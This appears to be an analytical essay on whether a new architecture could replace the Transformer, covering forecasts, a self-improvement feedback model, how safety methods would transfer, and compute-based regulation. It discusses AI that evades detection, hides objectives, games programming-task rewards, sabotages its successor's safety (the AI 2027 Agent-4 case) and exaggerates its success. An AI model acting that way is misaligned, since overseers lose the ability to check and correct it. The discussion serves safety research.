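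Other markets use different definitions. In Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a model qualifies as a transformer if attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing between tokens. Context-First DeltaNet, the design that the GPT-6 Astra team found, would probably qualify, although it is a degree 3 change on the scale used here. Jamba probably wouldn't. The market stood at 51% at the start of February 2026 and at 44% three weeks later.

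The Manifold market *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* resolves yes only if a model has a meaningfully different architecture and is a large improvement. Mixtures of experts don't count as different, but diffusion language models do. These refine a whole passage over several passes instead of writing it one token at a time. Many of them use a Transformer network, so a model that counts as a new architecture in this market could be classed as a Transformer elsewhere. The market price implied a 46% chance in August 2025, with three traders.

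Some markets also favour the current design when the evidence is unclear. In Manifold's *Will Transformer based architectures still be SOTA for language modelling by 2026?*, the market's creator promised to decide in the Transformer's favour if the result was too close to call. The Transformer might therefore win even if a new design matched its performance at half the cost.

Forecasters are generally less confident in the Transformer over longer horizons. In April 2026, Manifold's *Will transformer architectures lose their dominant position in deep learning before 2028?* stood at 15%. Alexander's formula gives 16% for the same period, but the market had only six traders, so the agreement may be luck. The formula is harder to reconcile with Manifold's *Will the most capable, public multimodal model at the end of 2027*, where a Transformer-like design stood at 63% in October 2025. Manifold's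 *Will the first robotic AGI be developed using a transformer-like architecture?*, which runs to 2100, stood at 31% in February 2026, with eight traders.

### How likely is a sudden shift?

In his comment on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt gives the most detailed probabilities from any one person. He considers a sudden jump equal to at least two years of ordinary AI progress (perhaps 400 times more effective compute), caused by a new paradigm or another large algorithmic advance. He puts the chance of such a jump at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence.

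A 400-fold jump would exceed even the Transformer's gain, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate was 352-fold at the scale of 2023. Much of that gain appeared only as budgets grew. A 10% chance of a 400-fold jump is therefore compatible with a far higher chance of another change like the Transformer.

Greenblatt puts the probability of a strong version of Byrnes's scenario at about 3%. In that version, a small team with less hardware than 32 H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has built powerful AI. He added that he might go slightly higher out of deference to people who think it is more likely.

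Two of his other estimates come closest to a forecast of whether successors would resemble the system that starts the loop. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the key paradigm up to full automation of AI research, counting RL on long tasks as part of that paradigm. He gives only around a 30% chance that developers get to superintelligence basically by scaling LLMs. On these estimates, an LLM probably starts the loop but probably leads to a different kind of system. He gives a sudden jump only a 20% chance, so he must expect most of the change to be gradual.

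Greenblatt said that the 65% wasn't very well considered, though he found it hard to imagine going below 30% or above 90%. He said he was more confused about his 30% estimate. Someone replied that 2030 to 2032 would be a better cut-off than 2035, because by then growth in computing must slow and developers will have used up the easily available text. If LLMs still hadn't automated AI research by then, that would be strong evidence that automating it requires a new paradigm.

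### What each forecast counts as a new paradigm

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that small differences in wording can have a large effect on expert forecasts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. The date for machines that could take over every occupation was 2116, 69 years later, even though the two outcomes sound almost the same. Definitions of a new paradigm differ from each other at least as much as these two outcomes do.

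| Forecast | What counts as a change | What doesn't count | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | An advance as large as the Transformer, or as deep learning | Smaller landmarks, such as chains of reasoning | 25% within 3 years, or about 5 for deep learning |
| Frankle–Rush wager | A leading model that isn't "Transformer-like" | A mixture of Transformer experts | 36% on Manifold (April 2026), 2% on Metaculus (November 2025) |
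| First AGI, on Manifold | Attention does less than half the mixing between tokens | Linear attention | 49% to 56% (February 2026) |
| Greenblatt | A sudden jump worth two years of progress | A gradual change, however deep | 10% before full automation of AI research, 20% before extreme superintelligence |
| AAAI survey | Anything AGI needs beyond scaling current approaches | More scale | 76% of respondents think scaling alone is unlikely to be enough |

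Suppose hybrids with a few attention layers slowly replace today's models over five years. This would probably count as a change under the first-AGI market. It wouldn't under Greenblatt's estimate, and the wager's wording would be open to dispute. Suppose instead that a developer trains a Transformer to learn mainly by acting in simulated worlds, with no text prediction. That would be a change of degree 4, the deepest on the scale used here, and might well be what many AAAI respondents thought was missing. But it wouldn't count as a change under the wager or most of the markets, because the network would still be a Transformer.

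One Manifold trader stopped betting against Frankle after concluding that researchers would mostly give up on architecture search and look for better ways to train with RL. That is a reason to expect the Transformer to survive but the learning method to change. A high price for "Transformer-like" in these markets is therefore only weak evidence that a self-improving system's successors would learn in the same way.

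## How would a change of architecture affect the speed of progress and today's safety work?

A new architecture could give AI systems a one-time gain in efficiency. It could also change how easily researchers find the next improvement, which matters more for the speed of self-improvement. Safety researchers could probably still run most of their current methods, but they would have to work out again what the results mean, and faster self-improvement would leave them less time to do it.

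### The feedback model

Chan and colleagues use a simple model of what happens once AI does all AI research. Let A be the quality of AI software and E the research effort. Software then improves at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

The exponent λ describes how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The number of chips stays fixed, but better software lets a company run more AI researchers on them, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

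A^(λ−β)

The returns to research effort, r, equal λ divided by β. If r is above 1, each improvement adds enough to the workforce to more than make up for new ideas getting harder to find, so progress speeds up. If r is 1, progress stays steady, and if r is below 1, it gradually slows.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that takes a researcher a working day. If expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models, it could do the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten.

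The best-known estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They compared growth in the number of published papers, their measure of effort, with growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% range for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields extend well below 1.

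Averaging the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software quality then raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. Chan and colleagues assume that the first takes 4.5 months. The pace is ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings, and nine doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

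By then, a year of progress at the old pace would take about five weeks. This assumes that r stays the same and that nothing else slows the loop, such as a shortage of computing power or data, long training runs, or tasks that AI can't yet do.

The 17-month estimate also depends on a λ of 1.40, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic because it implies that doubling the researchers would more than double the rate of progress. They hope that the ratio of λ to β, r, is more reliable than either number alone, but the timetable depends on the difference between λ and β. Halving both numbers would leave r unchanged but lengthen the time to a tenfold acceleration from 17 months to about 32.

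### A one-time tenfold gain

Suppose a new architecture arrives on the day AI research becomes fully automatic and lets a company run ten times as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips. For simplicity, assume that training the new system takes no time and that λ and β stay at Chan and colleagues' values.

A tenfold gain equals about 3.3 doublings, which would otherwise have taken 11 months, so the new architecture moves the company that far ahead on the same curve. The pace rises by a factor of 10^0.39, or about 2.5, and reaches ten times its starting value after 6 months instead of 17.

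But this calculation assumes the jump uses up as many ideas as 3.3 ordinary doublings. A new family of designs might offer many untried improvements. If researchers find ideas twice as easily after the switch, progress reaches the tenfold pace in about 2 months. In the extreme case, the jump uses up no ideas, and the pace immediately rises by a factor of 10^1.40, or about 25.

Ho and Whitfill also give a version in which computing power limits research. AI companies spend roughly two-thirds of their research money on compute. Under a standard economic formula, that share divides r by three if the stock of chips stays fixed, which puts all their estimates below 1. The last column of the table uses this version, again with a first doubling of 4.5 months.

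| Effect of the new architecture | Next doubling, r = 1.39 | Time to ten times the starting pace, r = 1.39 | Next doubling, r = 0.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new architecture | 4.5 months | 17 months | 4.5 months |
| Tenfold gain, ideas as scarce as after ordinary progress | 1.8 months | 6 months | 16 months |
| Tenfold gain, ideas twice as easy to find | 0.9 months | 2 months | 8 months |
| Tenfold gain that uses up no ideas | 5 days | Immediate | 1.5 months |

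With r below 1, a tenfold gain can slow later progress, because the easy ideas are gone and the extra researchers lack the chips to test the hard ones. Even if the gain uses up no ideas, progress speeds up only temporarily and returns to its original pace after a further sevenfold improvement. A one-time gain of any size therefore can't turn a self-improvement loop that is slowing down into one that keeps accelerating. To do that, a new architecture would have to change how fast ideas run out or how much computing power it takes to test them.

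Nobody knows how much computing power those tests need. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) fits two models to data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In the first, researchers can largely make up for a shortage of compute. The second assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and researchers can then hardly make up for a shortage at all. Greater efficiency doesn't remove the bottleneck in the second model, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion. A design whose small trials reliably predicted the results of large ones would help much more.

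### Why r might change

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that r, in its simplest form, is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both are hard to measure. Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of effort, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on compute. By their figures, effort grew by a factor of about 3.2 a year and efficiency by a factor of about 3, so r is 0.96 even before any penalty for scarce chips. Estimates of efficiency growth in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* range from a factor of 1.5 a year for small models to a factor of 10 for everything that goes into a model, so with the same measure of effort, r could be anywhere from 0.35 to 2.0.

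The estimates for language models also include the years when the field switched to the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gain up to 2023, on a logarithmic scale, to that switch. Without it, an r of 1.9 would fall to about 0.5. This calculation is rough because their accounting leaves out better training data, but it suggests that r may be above 1 only if a change as large as the Transformer occasionally happens. A forecaster who uses the historical r and then adds the gain from a new architecture may be counting the same kind of gain twice.

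Chan and colleagues add that a design like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with the training budget, would help less in a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. The historical r is therefore probably too high for such a loop.

A new architecture could make AI researchers smarter as well as cheaper to run. Ord points out that models in which A stands for efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably change very little. If the new system produced ideas that no number of older systems would have produced, the feedback model would underestimate the jump.

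The formula can't hold for long in any case, because with Chan and colleagues' numbers, A becomes infinite after about 19 months. Ord shows that a small change avoids this. If A grows at a rate of A·log(A) instead of a power of A above 1, progress is still faster than exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Past data can't show which of these formulas would hold at speeds nobody has seen yet.

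### Which safety methods would still work?

Tests of behaviour would carry over best, because a tester can give a system a task and record what it does without knowing how it works inside. Existing tests for dangerous abilities, or for good behaviour that appears only when a system seems to be watched, could run unchanged on a hybrid or a brain-like AGI. Automated auditors such as Anthropic's Petri, in which one AI puts another through many scenarios, could also run unchanged.

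Researchers could also repeat most experiments in which they deliberately train a flaw into a model. In one, a team at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and had other teams try to discover it. In another, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL, and researchers then checked whether it had become less trustworthy in general. Both experiments need only a system that people can train to do particular things, and researchers could reuse the programming tasks.

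Methods that rely on reading a model's written reasoning would be useless on a system that reasons only in internal states, even if the rest of its design were familiar.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, falls somewhere in between. One of its main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's internal numbers as a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and ideally each stands for a recognisable concept, such as a place or a programming error. There are reasons to expect this to work on other kinds of network. Whatever its design, a system with general knowledge needs only a little of it for any one task, and people can follow a few active parts more easily than thousands. Different systems may also learn similar features because they learn about the same world. If so, researchers could translate an unfamiliar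 network's features into those of a language model they already understand.

### Interpretability beyond the Transformer

Researchers have developed interpretability tools almost entirely on Transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, lists several open questions about designs like Mamba, including how they store information in a running summary and how to trace cause and effect from one update to the next.

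*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024), an early test, found that three Transformer tools mostly worked on Mamba and other modern recurrent networks. The first was a steering vector, which is the average difference in internal activity between examples of a behaviour and examples of its opposite. Adding it while a model runs makes the behaviour more or less likely. The second was the tuned lens, which reads a provisional prediction from each layer. The third was a set of probes that look for the right answer inside a model trained to give a wrong one. Steering also worked when applied to a model's running summary, which a Transformer doesn't have.

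Other tools needed rebuilding because many of them trace information through a Transformer by checking which tokens attend to which, and Mamba has no attention. *LaTIM* (2025) presents a way to rewrite Mamba's calculation as separate contributions from each token, which a tool designed for attention can use.

By 2026 researchers were working with more designs and larger models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a steering method developed on a Mamba model with 130 million weights and then applied to several other state-space models. The method had to be tuned once for each model, but not for each task. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes work with sparse autoencoders trained on a much larger model that combines attention and linear recurrence. The researchers tried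 to control five traits but instead found a single axis of agency.

The strongest claim of similarity comes from Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*. They compared features from a small Mamba model with those from Pythia, a small Transformer, over 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature they found the Pythia feature with the highest overlap,

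J = (tokens where both are active) / (tokens where at least one is active)

Nagaraj and colleagues report that 99.98% of Mamba's features are "aligned" with one of Pythia's, but they count any overlap above 0.35 as alignment, and the highest they found was 0.41. Even in the best-matched pair, both features were active on only 41% of the tokens where at least one was. They chose the cut-off after seeing the results and had no random baseline. Two unrelated features would reach 0.35 by chance if each were active on about 52% of tokens. Features in a sparse autoencoder should be active far less often than that, but they counted any activity above zero, so a baseline would have helped show whether the overlap was greater than chance. They cite a separate comparison by Wang and colleagues that also found broad similarity, using a different measure and the same Mamba model.

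These studies suggest that interpretability researchers would need months or a few years to adapt to a change of degree 3, but that most of what they know would still apply. The studies provide little evidence about a change of degree 4, because all of these models learned by predicting text. Nagaraj and colleagues suspect that the text influences a model's features more than the network does. If they are right, a Transformer that learned by acting in the world might be harder to interpret with today's knowledge than a Mamba model that learned from text.

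### Would the findings still hold?

A test can run without problems on a new system and still give misleading results. A questionnaire that reliably identifies which language models flatter their users might not predict whether a system that learns differently will do so. Flaws that researchers plant might also be less like those that arise naturally, and the new system might be better at noticing that it is being tested.

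Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) that the most reassuring finding about language models, their mostly seeming nice, wouldn't carry over to a different architecture at all. He thinks they seem nice because they imitate people. In text written by people, kind behaviour usually isn't the first step of a plot, so a model that imitates the kindness will mostly imitate the harmless behaviour that comes after it too.

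He illustrates how much imitation contributes with invented odds that a model will find a difficult mathematical proof: 10^−50 with random weights, 1 in 1,000 after pre-training, 1 in 100 after training on human feedback, and 30% after RL on problems with checkable answers. On these numbers, pre-training accounts for 47 of the 49.5 powers of ten of improvement, or 95%. RL has grown since he wrote that, and he said people should worry more about language models too if RL came to play a larger part.

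The brain-like AGI that Byrnes expects wouldn't imitate people by default. It would learn what people do by watching them, without coming to want to do the same. Its desires would come from a reward function, the code that scores its actions during learning. A reward function that punishes bad behaviour also rewards not getting caught, and Byrnes expects a capable learner to learn to avoid detection. He thinks today's training on human feedback wouldn't solve this, because it only makes small adjustments to behaviour that a language model already has. When developers push that training too hard, the model starts to produce nonsense. A much better reinforcement learner would instead become very good at getting whatever the code rewards.

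Byrnes also expects such a system to keep changing its weights as it works, so the results of a safety test would apply only to the system as it was that day. These changes would also make it harder for a weaker, trusted AI to supervise a stronger one. If the stronger AI had spent six months building up a company, the supervisor couldn't judge even 0.1% of its decisions in isolation, because each one would depend on what the stronger AI had learned along the way.

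Ryan Greenblatt, who also disputed Byrnes's forecast of a sudden leap, replied in the comments on *Foom & Doom 2* that he thinks interpretability and training on human feedback would transfer straightforwardly, even to a system like MuZero. MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind program, learned board and video games by planning with a model it had built from experience. Greenblatt also expects developers to use language models as components of such a system, which would make the transition gradual. But he agrees that the two kinds of AI can be very different for alignment.

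Greenblatt is probably right that the techniques could be applied to a new architecture. Human feedback can train many kinds of learner, and steering vectors already work on Mamba. Byrnes's argument is mostly about what the techniques would achieve, and it is stronger on that point, because the evidence that current models are well-behaved comes from systems that were first trained to imitate people. But he has no working brain-like AGI to test, so his claim that it would be ruthless by default is a prediction from theory.

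He doesn't consider the problem hopeless, because developers would write the reward function themselves, and he guesses that the human genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. He is trying to work out what those lines do. If he is right about the next paradigm, this sort of research would be more useful than most work on language models and would have to be finished before the new system existed.

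Even if researchers could repeat every experiment, doing so would take time. The 2024 study of recurrent networks appeared about four months after Mamba. In the worked example above, software would improve a further 6.5-fold in the four months after a tenfold jump. AI systems that do research could speed up the safety work too, if their developers assigned them to it.

### Language models as builders of their successors

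Safety research on language models could also help indirectly, because these models will probably do much of the work of building whatever replaces them. A model with goals of its own could pass those goals on or undermine attempts to make the successor safe, as Agent-4 does in the *AI 2027* scenario. A well-aligned model could design safety tests for the successor, repeat earlier safety experiments on it and look for mistakes in its training.

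For that, the model has to have no secret plan, make a real effort on work that people can't easily check, and admit when it has failed. A model that exaggerated its success could, without any bad intent, leave its developers with a dangerous successor and false confidence in it. Research on honesty and on tasks with no clear answer would therefore be valuable even if no later system resembled a language model.

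Byrnes doubts that this route would help much. He wrote in 2025 that language models were basically fine but not competent enough to make a huge difference. That looks less convincing now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, in a proof that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems working on their own have beaten human experts on a safety research problem. Byrnes also argued that if language models did become capable enough, they would invent the more dangerous paradigm themselves, unless they were wiser than people and better at coordinating. This objection still has force, since a more helpful and reliable model is also more useful to anyone trying to build its replacement quickly.

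### Rules that depend on training compute

Several governments have used training compute to decide which AI models need extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The US set a threshold of 10^26 in its AI Diffusion Framework, which it withdrew in 2025, and California uses the same threshold in its frontier AI law. Regulators like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate training compute before training the model. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them only as a first filter, which regulators should update and combine with other measures.

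Compute thresholds are already becoming a worse filter. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that when the EU drafted its law, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of training compute, and more pre-training reliably produced stronger models. Developers now also use synthetic data, larger models that teach smaller ones, and reasoning training, and the rules often fail to count the compute these methods use. Kaplan reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold at that level would miss them.

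More efficient methods make a fixed compute threshold too high. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, as Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated, a one-time tenfold gain equals 15 months of ordinary progress. Byrnes's estimate for a brain-like AGI, at most about 2 × 10^22 operations, is 500 times below the EU's threshold. A drop that large would equal three and a half years of progress at the same rate.

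Larger training budgets, meanwhile, make the same threshold too low. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from a similar projection that regulators must either deal with many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it makes a new, more efficient method even easier to miss, but lowering it to 2 × 10^22 would also catch models trained with the old method that are far weaker than GPT-3.

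A rule about large training runs wouldn't stop people from discovering the new method either. According to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), developing FlashAttention took about 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the EU's threshold. The paper catalogued innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates that researchers with no more than eight H100 chips could have developed about half of them.

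In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes is pessimistic about regulation. If tens of thousands of groups could train a superintelligence, knowing what runs in every large data centre would help only a little. He thinks governments are very unlikely to regulate people who experiment with toy models and publish the results. He also warns that campaigns against language models can end up helping researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful, since those researchers can say they dislike language models too.

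Rules based on what a system can do would work better after a change of method than rules based on compute. The EU can already designate a model that falls below its compute threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities and number of users. Chan and colleagues suggest stronger reporting and auditing for companies whose AI is especially good at AI research, including reports on how fast their algorithms are improving. Those reports would show a sudden jump in efficiency if it happened inside such a company, which is likely if early versions of the new method need as much hardware as Greenblatt expects. If a small group found the new method using ten chips, as Byrnes expects, regulators might learn of it only after the system was running.
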